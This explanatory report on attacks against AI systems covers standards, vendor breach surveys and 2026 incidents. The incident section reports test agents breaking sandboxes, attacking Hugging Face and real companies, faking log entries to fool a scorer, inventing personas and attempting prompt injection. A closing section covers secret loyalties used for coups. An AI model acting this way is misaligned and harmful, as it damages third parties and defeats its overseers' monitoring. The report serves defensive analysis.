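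Both documents cite indirect prompt injection, in which instructions are hidden in content a model reads, as one reason AI needs special rules. Yet no provision in the ETSI standard specifically requires operators to keep untrusted content away from components that can take actions, or to record what enters an assistant's memory. The closest provision is a general requirement to design systems to withstand adversarial attacks. A firm could interpret that as requiring separate models for reading content and making payments, or as requiring only a filter.

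ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own. A company has to follow a European standard only if a law or contract requires it. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) presents the standard as a help in meeting the cybersecurity provisions of the EU AI Act. Two other European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are developing the standards that will underpin the Act itself.

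On *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), the web page that accompanies its code, the UK government promised to revise the code's text to match ETSI's. It had published no revision by May 2026. On 19 October 2026, ministers tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would help the government learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Secondary legislation and consultation with industry would follow. Nothing in the article suggests that the amendment would make the code compulsory.

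The American guidance is less advanced. NIST maintains SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls, and a control overlay adapts a selection of them to one kind of system. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* lists planned overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and developers. NIST says organisations will be able to use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

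No overlay was final in December 2026. The newest document on the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, was still a January outline that covers predictive systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Its candidate controls include least privilege, event logging, control of configuration changes and provenance records, all of which would also suit the building firm's assistant. NIST (2026) had planned to release the first two drafts for public comment by the third fiscal quarter, which ended in June, but the page listed neither at the start of December.

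In the page's most recent change, NIST renamed the overlays project on 20 October, after an executive order of 29 September required US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST plans to release the volume on agents last and to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

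## What AI security companies say, and how much tampering is on record

Most of the controls in the official guidance cost money, and many companies sell them. Those companies also publish much of what buyers, journalists and politicians read about attacks on AI, including most of the statistics. Their surveys suggest far more tampering than anyone has documented. Their executives disagree about the risk of human extinction from AI.

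### What the companies argue and what they sell

Ani Chaudhuri, who then ran the data-security company Dasera, saw no conflict between securing today's AI and preventing extinction. In a 2023 comment for the trade publication SC Media, he called the poisoning of AI models a real threat, much like malware in ordinary software, but thought it extreme to give up OpenAI's products because of it. He wanted developers to clean their training data and publish something like a food label for each model. He also welcomed the Center for AI Safety's statement, published that week, as a sign that the industry wanted to work with others.

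In TechRadar's *Stop worrying about an AI apocalypse*, Karolis Kaciulis, an engineer at Surfshark, dismissed a new round of extinction warnings in September 2026 as "clearly a marketing move". He said the real problems were fraud, lost privacy and the environmental impact of data centres, and did not list tampering among them. Surfshark sells tools against scams and a VPN, which hides a customer's internet traffic. The article carried an advertisement for these products and Surfshark's estimate that deepfake fraud has cost $2.19 billion worldwide. Kaciulis also suggested, without offering evidence, that language models may have stopped improving.

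Daryl Flack, a partner at the consultancy Avella Security, told ITPro's *AI risk decoded* in the autumn of 2026 that it is equally unhelpful to insist that AI will end humanity and to call everyone who worries about autonomous systems a scaremonger. He wants companies to monitor their AI systems, restrict what those systems can access and be able to stop them quickly. Mark Molyneux of Commvault, which sells backup and recovery software, told the same reporter that companies should ask whether they could restore their systems to a known good state after an attack.

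HiddenLayer has come closest to ranking tampering above other dangers. In a post promoting an interview with its chief executive, Chris Sestito, the company wrote that he explains why data poisoning is "one of the most urgent threats facing humanity". Sestito himself may have put it more carefully, but BetaNews' *77 percent of companies have seen breaches in their AI* quotes him as calling AI "the most vulnerable technology ever to be deployed in production systems". HiddenLayer sells software that scans models, simulates attacks on them and monitors them in use. No published poisoning experiment comes close to showing a threat to humanity.

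In December 2023 Protect AI's chief executive, Ian Swanson, told a US House subcommittee that the widespread use of unexamined open-source AI could lead to something like the SolarWinds incident, in which intruders hid malicious code in a software company's updates, which its customers then installed. In his written statement, *Testimony of Ian Swanson* (2023), he recommended a standard bill of materials for machine learning, protection for open-source AI software, and a continued role for startups in making policy. He also said that the makers and users of AI should be required to manage its risks, and that they must scan their models. Protect AI was a startup that scanned models, so such a law would have brought it customers. Swanson gave no example of an attack on an AI system and didn't mention extinction.

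When the same subcommittee returned to AI security in June 2026, the witnesses talked mostly about AI that finds and exploits flaws in ordinary software. The transcript, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026), includes testimony from Jack Cable, who runs Corridor, a company that secures code written by AI. Cable said the central problem was the speed and scale at which people can now introduce, find and exploit old kinds of vulnerability, rather than the emergence of new ones. Swanson had stressed threats unique to AI, but he was talking about the models themselves, while Cable was talking about the code that AI writes. In the law firm Pillsbury's summary of the hearing, the topic closest to tampering was concern about the origins of Chinese open-weight models.

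### How far to trust an interested party

Nearly all of these people recommend something close to what their companies sell, but that doesn't make them wrong. Swanson asked the subcommittee whether any company or agency could list every model it uses, the data each one processes and the staff who work with it. A bank can check this for itself, and if it can't produce the list, it has a problem whether or not Protect AI makes money from solving it. Some founders also went into the business because they already believed in the danger.

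Statistics need more caution, because readers usually can't check them. The company chooses whom to ask, words the questions and decides which answers to publish.

A vendor's high figure for attacks on AI can be honest and still be weak evidence that attacks are common, because the vendor can define "attack" broadly or leave a dull result unpublished. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader thinks attacks are equally likely to be common or rare. If an independent researcher has a 90% chance of reporting a high rate when attacks are common and a 10% chance when they are rare, a high figure from that researcher should raise the reader's confidence that attacks are common from 50% to 90%. If a vendor has the same 90% chance when attacks are common but a 60% chance when they are rare, its high figure should raise the reader's confidence only to 60%.

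Cable told Congress that, in Corridor's own data, 13% of code changes made by AI agents contain vulnerabilities, and that giving an agent the right context reduces vulnerabilities by 60% among Corridor's customers. The 60% figure needs outside confirmation most, because it measures the benefit of the company's own service. There is less reason to suspect the 13% figure, which is, if anything, less alarming than the academic benchmarks he cited, in which even the best models introduced vulnerabilities about a third of the time.

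IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* says that incidents involving companies' own AI "remain limited", though it adds "for now". This admission deserves more weight because IBM sells security products for AI and has an interest in saying otherwise.

The same test applies to the AI developers who warn of extinction. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the 2023 statement, and all three companies profit when people believe their models are powerful. Strict rules might also burden smaller rivals more than these three. But warnings can frighten customers and invite regulation. Caution can also cost the companies money. ITPro reports that OpenAI scrapped its plans for a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had become harder to monitor.

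No one can determine from these motives whether a very capable AI system could escape human control. Outsiders can examine the arguments and experiments. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the same statement, and neither was running an AI company.

The developers' private figures deserve the same caution as the security companies'. Verizon's 2026 breach report includes an analysis of 793 people or groups whom Anthropic had penalised for misusing its Claude models. *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026), a detailed summary by the security practitioner Juan Carlos Munera, says that fewer than 1% of them were rated a high or critical risk. The analysis covers only the misuse that Anthropic detected, and outsiders can't tell how much went undetected.

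AI developers can benefit from reassurance about AI risk as well as from alarm. Chris Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of six large AI companies. He told the 2026 hearing that there was already a strong foundation for managing the threats. Security companies can also benefit from alarm about advanced AI. In a follow-up survey in May 2026, IBM (2026) found that 85% of organisations planned to spend more on security after hearing what the newest models could do in cyberattacks, compared with 64% that had planned to spend more after suffering a breach.

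### Why the surveys disagree

HiddenLayer (2024) announced in March 2024 that 77% of companies had identified breaches of their AI in the past year. Two months later HackerOne, which organises outside hackers to test companies' systems, said that one third of companies had experienced an AI-related security incident (Industry Today, *1/3 of Companies Experienced an AI Security Incident*, 2024). In 2026 FusionAuth, which sells login software, found that 65% of respondents had suffered a confirmed incident related to AI and identity (*Report Connects AI Security Confidence, Likelihood of Breach*).

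The figures of 77% and 33% for the spring of 2024 can't both be the true rate of attacks. The companies asked different people about different events, and someone who reports an "AI-related incident" may mean a fake voice on the telephone, a leaked password or a poisoned model. Some surveys measure concern instead of counting events. Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), for example, reports that 92% of security leaders are concerned about AI agents in their workforce.

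In its 2025 survey, HiddenLayer traced 45% of AI breaches to malware in models from public repositories, 33% to chatbots and 21% to third-party applications. Malware in a model counts as tampering if someone added it to a genuine model, but a "chatbot" breach could be a planted instruction or just an answer that revealed a customer's address.

For the 2026 edition, HiddenLayer (2026) blamed malware in public model and code repositories for 35% of breaches and linked one breach in eight to AI agents. The company says in its press release that it surveyed 250 IT and security leaders. On the web page for the same report, HiddenLayer's *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026), it advertises research from more than 500 security professionals. The larger number may include people consulted in some other way, but neither page explains the difference.

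IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that AI breaches mostly began in the systems around the model, such as connected applications and badly configured cloud services, whereas HiddenLayer found that malicious models were the main problem. IBM also found that it made little difference whether the model was open-source or from a vendor. Each company's finding matches its business, since HiddenLayer scans models and IBM protects the systems around them. IBM's finding appears above an advertisement for its data-security products. Both findings could be honest, because each company asks about what it knows, but a bank that read only IBM's would spend its money very differently from one that read only HiddenLayer's.

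### What IBM counts as an AI breach

IBM's 2025 report is worth examining closely because it prints some of its questions and is unusually open about its methods. The Ponemon Institute, which does the research for IBM, conducted 3,470 interviews at 600 organisations, a more thorough approach than a quick online poll.

IBM's study included only organisations that had suffered a data breach. Of the 600 studied, 13% said an incident involving an AI model or application had led to a breach. Because of how the organisations were selected, this figure isn't the share of all companies that have had an AI breach. IBM also warns that its sampling "wasn't scientific", so nobody can calculate a margin of error.

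IBM asked the 78 organisations (13% of 600) what kind of incident they had suffered and allowed more than one answer. Thirty per cent named the supply chain, which in IBM's usage includes compromised applications and plug-ins. Twenty-four per cent named model inversion, in which an attacker works out private training data from a model's answers. Twenty-one per cent named evasion, 17% prompt injection and 15% data poisoning.

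That is about 13 organisations with prompt injection and 12 with poisoning, or at most about 4% of the 600. Some of the supply-chain incidents may also have involved tampering, but IBM doesn't say how many. It also doesn't explain how the 12 organisations knew that somebody had poisoned their data. This is a serious gap, because poisoned models usually behave normally in tests. A respondent may have seen proof of an attack or guessed at the cause of some bad answers.

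IBM defines a data breach as an event in which personal, financial or other confidential records are "potentially put at risk", even if there is no attacker and nothing is changed. This definition matters most for shadow AI, IBM's term for AI that employees use without their employer's approval. When asked "Has your organization experienced a security incident involving shadow AI?", 20% of respondents said yes, 69% said no and 11% were unsure.

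Suppose an employee of the bank in the earlier example pastes 3,000 customers' account details into a personal chatbot account to draft letters. This could count as a breach, because the records have left the bank's control. The bank could also answer yes to IBM's question, because the employee used an unapproved AI tool. But nobody has tampered with a model, and the leak is an ordinary one, much as if the employee had emailed the list to a private address.

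Verizon's figures on shadow AI also need care, because the 45% in its announcement is described differently in a summary of the full report. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that employees' use of unapproved AI tripled to 45%. According to Munera's summary, 45% of employees regularly use AI on company devices, and 67% of those use personal accounts, which would mean that about 30% of employees use unapproved accounts. Munera rightly treats shadow AI as a problem of data loss rather than malware.

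An attack on an AI product can also be an ordinary theft. In 2025 attackers stole login tokens from Drift, a sales chatbot made by Salesloft, and used them to take customer data from Salesforce. The theft did not depend on how the chatbot answered questions. A company that lost data this way could still truthfully report that an AI application had been compromised.

IBM's 2026 study covered 602 breached organisations. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the share reporting an incident with an AI model or application had risen from 13% to 21% (about 126 organisations). The most common causes were compromised applications, interfaces or plug-ins (27%) and cloud misconfigurations (27%). The 2025 report did not include misconfiguration among its five types of incident, so the two breakdowns are hard to compare. IBM also draws a new sample each year. AI breaches probably became more common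 as companies adopted more AI, but the study can't show how much of the increase involved tampering.

### Demonstrations, attacks and losses

Researchers have demonstrated many attacks in the laboratory. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) analysed 359 papers on AI security and safety from four security conferences between 2020 and 2024. Many such papers report high success rates. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an attack on systems that look up documents before answering, which succeeded more than 90% of the time by adding five malicious documents for each targeted question. This shows that the attack can work when the attacker knows which questions people will ask and can add documents to the collection, but not that anyone has done it outside a laboratory.

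Large counts of "incidents" are often counts of flaws. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) describes a collection of 7,714 incidents involving language models, of which 6,639 have usable labels. About 95% of the labelled entries (6,297) come from public databases of software vulnerabilities. An entry in such a database records a flaw and often its repair, but the flaw may never have harmed anyone. For example, Microsoft fixed the Copilot flaw EchoLeak before anyone is known to have exploited it.

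The other 342 labelled entries come from a database of harm and controversy. They read like news stories about discriminatory algorithms and misused deepfakes, which rarely concern tampering. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of security risks, also supplied 46 incidents involving AI agents. When the researchers classified these with the same scheme, they reproduced only 26% of the existing labels, so a count of poisoning cases depends a good deal on who classifies the incidents.

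Developers' own reports show a similar pattern. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025), a study of security problems that developers reported in AI projects, counts 63 problems with prompts and other inputs, 48 with exposed data and 29 with data integrity. One of the 29 was a warning that people running untrusted computers might tamper with the Open-Assistant project's data. Another concerned a model that inserted unwanted web links after somebody fine-tuned it on data that had been badly processed, perhaps through carelessness.

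Real-world attacks are fewer, and the databases that record them also include other kinds of entries. The 2025 study of AI companies' disclosure policies linked 320 entries in the AI Incident Database to 47 companies, but that database also covers discrimination and misinformation. ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI kept by the US research organisation MITRE, includes researchers' exercises such as PoisonGPT alongside real incidents, so not every case study has a victim.

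The better-documented attacks are few. ReversingLabs found two malicious models on Hugging Face, a researcher found hidden instructions in 18 academic papers, and Microsoft found 50 messages from 31 companies designed to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. xAI acknowledged an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. In most of these cases, nobody has established how much harm resulted.

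One security company reports far larger numbers. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) describes a roughly fivefold rise between March and May 2026 in longer malicious instructions, the kind that attackers tend to hide in documents and web pages. By May, these made up nearly 1% of the prompts the company observed. These are detections by Check Point's own tools, not successful attacks, and they may include false alarms. If the tools wrongly flagged one harmless prompt in 200, false alarms would make up about half of the 1%. False alarms are less likely to explain the increase, unless the company changed its tools or its mix of customers in those months.

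Measured losses are the scarcest evidence. IBM's 2026 study puts the average cost of a breach involving prompt injection at $5.89 million, and one involving model inversion at $6.07 million. Each figure covers the whole breach, including the investigation, letters to customers and lost business, and IBM doesn't separate out the losses caused by the injected prompt itself. In 2025, breaches in which attackers targeted a company's AI cost $4.46 million on average, compared with $4.44 million for all breaches. The gap was wider in 2026. *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls* (Joos, 2026) gives $5.33 million for incidents involving AI and $4.70 million for the rest.

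IBM publishes averages and keeps the organisations anonymous, so readers can't trace any of its poisoning cases from the planted data to the financial loss. Munera's summary of Verizon's report, which covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, mentions AI as a tool for attackers and as a place where employees leak data, but describes no case of a poisoned model. *Beyond Predictable Paths*, an academic paper from September 2026 on how to report AI security incidents, also finds extensive research but "relatively few documented operational incidents".

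### Whether the danger is overstated

These numbers give sceptics a strong case. After years of warnings about poisoned data, the best-known breach study includes about 12 organisations that report such an attack, and nobody outside the study can check those reports. Criminals have little reason to poison a model when they can steal a password or exploit an unpatched flaw, and Verizon found that 31% of breaches began with a software flaw.

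John Halstead of the Centre for the Governance of AI told Transformer in 2025, for its article *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, that the damage from cyberattacks "just doesn't seem all that big in the grand scheme of things". NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in 2017, was potentially the costliest cyberattack in history, at about $10 billion. Halstead said that other very large attacks usually cost hundreds of millions. He was discussing criminals who use AI to attack other systems, but if cyberattacks of every kind have rarely cost more than hundreds of millions, tampering with AI, which is a small part of them, has presumably cost much less.

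NotPetya is a poor example for a sceptic about tampering, though, because it first spread after attackers altered the updates to a Ukrainian accounting program. Its victims had installed software from a supplier they trusted, and thousands of companies could end up with the same backdoored model in the same way. The $10 billion total therefore gives some idea of what tampering with a widely shared product can cost. Even an attack on one company can be very expensive. Munera reports that ransomware halted production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for five weeks in 2025 and caused £1.9 billion in damage.

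In the same article, the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz objected to any reliance on past losses. She argued that companies have never used language models in this way before, so no database can be used to predict what will go wrong, and people may feel safer than they are. Her point is fair, but it applies to every new technology, including many that turned out to be harmless. It is a reason to distrust low estimates of the risk, though it doesn't support any particular high estimate.

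Bruce Schneier, a security expert, told Transformer that he wasn't worried, because in the long run defenders can use AI to find and fix flaws before attackers reach them. He based this partly on early experiments in which AI systems were not very good at breaking into networks. He expected them to improve, and they did so quickly. In June 2026, Google's Sandra Joyce told Congress that her team had found the first evidence of criminals using AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. Cable told the same hearing that Anthropic had disclosed 1,500 flaws found by its Mythos model, and that only 6% had been fixed. Defenders may still win in the long run, but this was a poor start. Schneier's argument also applies better to software flaws than to tampering, since nobody can patch a backdoor in a model's weights until somebody has found it.

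The main reply to sceptics is that tampering is hard to notice. A backdoored model passes ordinary tests, and a false note in an assistant's memory looks like any other note. HiddenLayer reports that 31% of organisations don't know whether they had an AI breach in the past year, and that 53% admit to having withheld a breach report for fear of a backlash. HiddenLayer is a vendor, and these figures support its case. But IBM also found uncertainty in 2025, when 78 of the breached organisations it studied said their breach had involved an AI incident and about 48 more (8%) couldn't tell.

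When detection is poor, companies are more likely to miss the cause of a loss than the loss itself. If a planted instruction sends £4,000 of a building firm's money to a thief, the firm will eventually notice that the money is gone, but may blame an ordinary invoice scam. Hidden tampering could therefore account for a larger share of known fraud than the records show, but it can't add much to the total that companies already know they have lost. This reasoning doesn't cover backdoors that nobody has triggered yet, which have caused no loss so far, or biased advice from a tampered assistant, which may cost users money without their ever realising it.

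Sceptics also have to account for AI systems' growing exposure to tampering. Dom Selvon of the consultancy Valliance told ITPro that companies are "handing software agents real credentials and authority" and having them read emails and websites that outsiders can write to. A planted instruction can now trigger a payment, where it once would have produced a silly answer. Past losses mostly date from when AI systems could do much less, so they are probably a poor guide to losses over the next few years.

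Vendors exaggerate when they claim that most companies have suffered tampering with their AI, or that data poisoning threatens humanity. Nobody has good evidence for either claim. The more modest claim that a bank should protect an AI assistant before letting it move money rests instead on experiments that outsiders can repeat and on past attacks on ordinary software.

Better records would narrow the disagreement. In HiddenLayer's survey, 85% of respondents supported mandatory disclosure of breaches, though more than half admitted they had kept quiet about one. A disclosure rule would help most if it counted leaked customer lists separately from tampering and required companies to report whether anyone had altered a model's data, weights, code, instructions or memory, how they knew, and what it cost them.

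## AI agents that tamper with other systems

In the attacks described so far, a person set out to tamper with an AI system. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each reported that, during tests, AI agents had attacked outsiders' computers that nobody had told them to attack.

The tests measured how well the models could hack. Before releasing a model, developers want to know what a criminal could do with it, so testers give an agent a practice target and switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The agent runs in a sandbox, an environment designed to keep it from reaching other systems.

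### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. For each task, the agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program and bring back a secret code as proof. Some of the tasks may be impossible, as OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that 198 of them have never been solved by any model.

The agents had no direct internet access, but they could download software packages from a server inside OpenAI. Agents that were stuck began leaving one another messages there, and some then exploited a previously unknown flaw in the server to get online. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the improvised message board, about 700 of which joined an attack on Hugging Face, a library of AI models. About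 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

The two accounts differ on why the agents chose Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents were looking for the solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to generate the secret codes. But they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had used the wrong method, so they wanted to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it.

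Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the Hugging Face workers that process datasets. They got in by using login credentials that users had left exposed online and by exploiting flaws in the company's software. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling one worker to administrator-level access to several clusters of computers. They downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. They also changed code in a private repository, but the change never reached the live product.

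The bank in the earlier example gets its model from Hugging Face, so it would want to know whether the agents had altered any models there. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or software packages, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox—and caused chaos*. The agents did tamper with OpenAI's own package server, where they stored their own program under the name of a trusted one. Any test that requested the trusted program could have received theirs instead, but OpenAI found no sign that this happened.

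Several safeguards were missing or failed. OpenAI had given many of its research jobs the same credential for the package server, and in June agents used that credential to get administrator access. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test. The server broke down a week later. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were online again the next day. OpenAI didn't link its agents to the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made it public.

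OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of the agents' chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. The company says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Outsiders haven't confirmed this, and the independent investigation didn't cover how well OpenAI's safeguards work.

### Claude models on the open internet

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The prompt had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the tests.

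In four of the runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the practice target, so it attacked the real company, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In each run it eventually recognised that the system was real but did not stop.

Another model, Mythos 5, published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. Mythos 5 obtained that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems. Early in the run, the model reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet was real. It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computer's clock showed the year 2026.

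In the third case, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the company had nothing to do with the test.

Nobody had checked that the machines were offline or watched the tests as they ran, and the prompt set no limits on where Claude could look. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the break-ins.

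That first review also missed some runs. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. Anthropic found no other case as severe, which is reassuring, but the result depends on a Claude model's judgement of other Claude models.

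### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In ten of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

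In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It invented several people to press the maintainer to accept the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also attempted prompt injection by planting instructions where it expected other AI systems to read them. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI adds that in several cases the outcome depended on alert people, and there was no technical barrier to stop a more capable agent.

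AISI had no monitoring specifically for watching the agents as they worked. Its security team noticed the problem when a general monitoring system detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

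### Poor containment or early loss of control

Some security practitioners blamed the test setup. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar called the Hugging Face attack "more of a containment story than an attacker story". Eric Brandwine of Amazon similarly argued in SC Media's *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox* that security boundaries belong in the infrastructure, where an agent's reasoning can't override them. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University told IT Brew that OpenAI had perhaps been "a little sloppy".

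Anthropic's four incidents fit this reading well. They all happened in tests from one supplier, on machines that were online by mistake, and the three in the July report needed only basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. Disconnecting the machines would have prevented all four. Anthropic itself considers its first three cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, though it has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells the models.

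Faulty tasks also contributed. At OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among the 198 that no model has solved. Some of AISI's prompts misled agents into believing that they had to go beyond the task to succeed. But AISI notes that agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

On the other reading, the incidents are early evidence of the loss of control that long-term warnings describe, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. OpenAI's case supports this reading more than Anthropic's does, because OpenAI's agents found their own way out of a sandbox. Wijk and colleagues also report that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, yet over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the time quickly joined it.

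Poor isolation also can't explain why some models behaved worse than others. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* describes further findings that AISI and Anthropic published in October about the attack on the open-source project. When Anthropic restarted the run from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with between 0% and 13% for three other models. The transcript came from Mythos 5, which may have made the attack a more natural next step for it than for the others. AISI also found that Mythos 5 kept going after being told repeatedly that its targets were real people with no connection to the test. The model often reasoned its way back to the mistaken belief that everything was simulated, but that belief can't fully account for its decision to continue.

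OpenAI traced part of the problem to training. One agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Over part of one training run, agents became more likely to probe systems they were not supposed to access. In a summary of its findings, OpenAI calls the models' actions misaligned with their assigned tasks.

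The agents were trying to pass a test, and their behavior doesn't show that they wanted power. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and Wijk and colleagues found that the agents tampered with their transcripts to deceive the scorer, not people. But the argument for long-term risk made by Nick Bostrom and others doesn't depend on a model wanting power for its own sake. They argue that access, resources and concealment are useful for almost any goal, so a capable system may seek them as a means to an ordinary one. The agents at OpenAI did something like this on a small scale.

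The incidents are much weaker evidence that people could not have stopped the agents. AISI ended its tests within an hour of the alert, and by 25 July OpenAI had shut down the research model. OpenAI also reports, from experiments it calls preliminary, that its usual product software and system prompt can reduce such attacks to less than 1% of the rate it saw with its simpler research prompts.

The incidents also don't show how common such behaviour is. Evaluators at METR (2026) said in August that an initial scan of their own tests found no agents hacking third parties. But METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. No rate can be calculated from that list because nobody knows how many runs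 it was drawn from.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The review was about AI that speeds up AI research, so it is only indirectly relevant to break-ins.

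The two readings are compatible, because one explains how the agents reached real systems and the other explains why they attacked them. Better isolation would probably have prevented most of the harm, but it would not have changed what the models were willing to do. Companies also usually have to connect an agent to other systems for it to do its work.

### Controls that serve both concerns

People worried about tampering and people worried about misaligned agents would want many of the same controls, since most of those controls don't depend on who or what is misbehaving.

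Isolation keeps intruders away from a model and keeps the model away from outside systems. OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, so that a single flaw does not give the code access to the internet. Least privilege, which means granting only the access a task needs, limits the damage when isolation fails. If each of OpenAI's research jobs had held its own credential, valid only for the packages it needed, an agent that misused one would have had access to less. Least privilege also protects the building firm from a planted instruction to pay a thief.

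Logs help investigators find out what happened. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). But the agents at OpenAI learned to run one command while appearing to run another, and Wijk and colleagues found such false entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. The false entries they spotted were small tests, but they can't rule out better-hidden ones. OpenAI says that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true only if Wijk and colleagues were reading a different record from those logs. A log should be stored where the agent can't write to it, and somebody has to act on what it shows.

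Protecting the weights stops a thief from copying them or an intruder from planting a backdoor. It would also stop a misaligned model from copying itself to another computer or changing its own weights to resist correction. None of the three organisations reported a model doing either. After the attack, OpenAI moved the research model's weights to restricted storage and began changing the keys that protect them.

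Checking the training data can catch both examples poisoned by an outsider and a developer's own mistakes, but each requires a different check. A signed record of where each example came from helps catch the poisoned ones. It wouldn't have revealed that some of OpenAI's training tasks rewarded cheating, because OpenAI had set those tasks itself. Somebody would have had to look at what the agents did to earn their rewards.

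Integrity controls on other people's systems also help against a misaligned agent. The maintainer who refused the malicious code protected the project's integrity, and it didn't matter that an AI had written the code. A company that installs only packages from publishers it has approved would not have run the package that Mythos 5 published.

### A model with a secret loyalty

Most tampering described so far would cause harm that a company could recover from, but a secret loyalty might cause irreversible harm. A model has a secret loyalty if somebody has covertly trained it to serve one person or group while it appears to serve everyone. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group could use such models to seize control of a country.

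Suppose a senior engineer at an AI company adds a few thousand examples to the last stage of training that teach the model to help a certain politician whenever it can do so unnoticed. The company doesn't know about the examples, so it signs the model and sells it to banks, ministries and the armed forces. Every copy has the same loyalty. For years the copies do their ordinary work. Then, during a disputed election, they delay some orders, pass on others and don't report what they have seen.

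The harm from a successful coup could last because the people who would normally repair it might have lost the power to do so. A bank can install a clean model after an ordinary attack, but after a coup the new rulers would decide which models the army and the courts used. Davidson and colleagues also point out that if AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, a loyal model could pass its loyalty on to them, so a company might replace the original model without removing the problem.

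This is tampering even if the company's chief executive ordered it, because the customers bought a model that was supposed to serve them. Signing offers no protection because the signature would come from the company itself. More useful controls would prevent anyone from single-handedly changing the training data, keep a record of every change, and let outsiders examine both the record and the model. Scanners might help, but the backdoors they have found were much simpler than this one.

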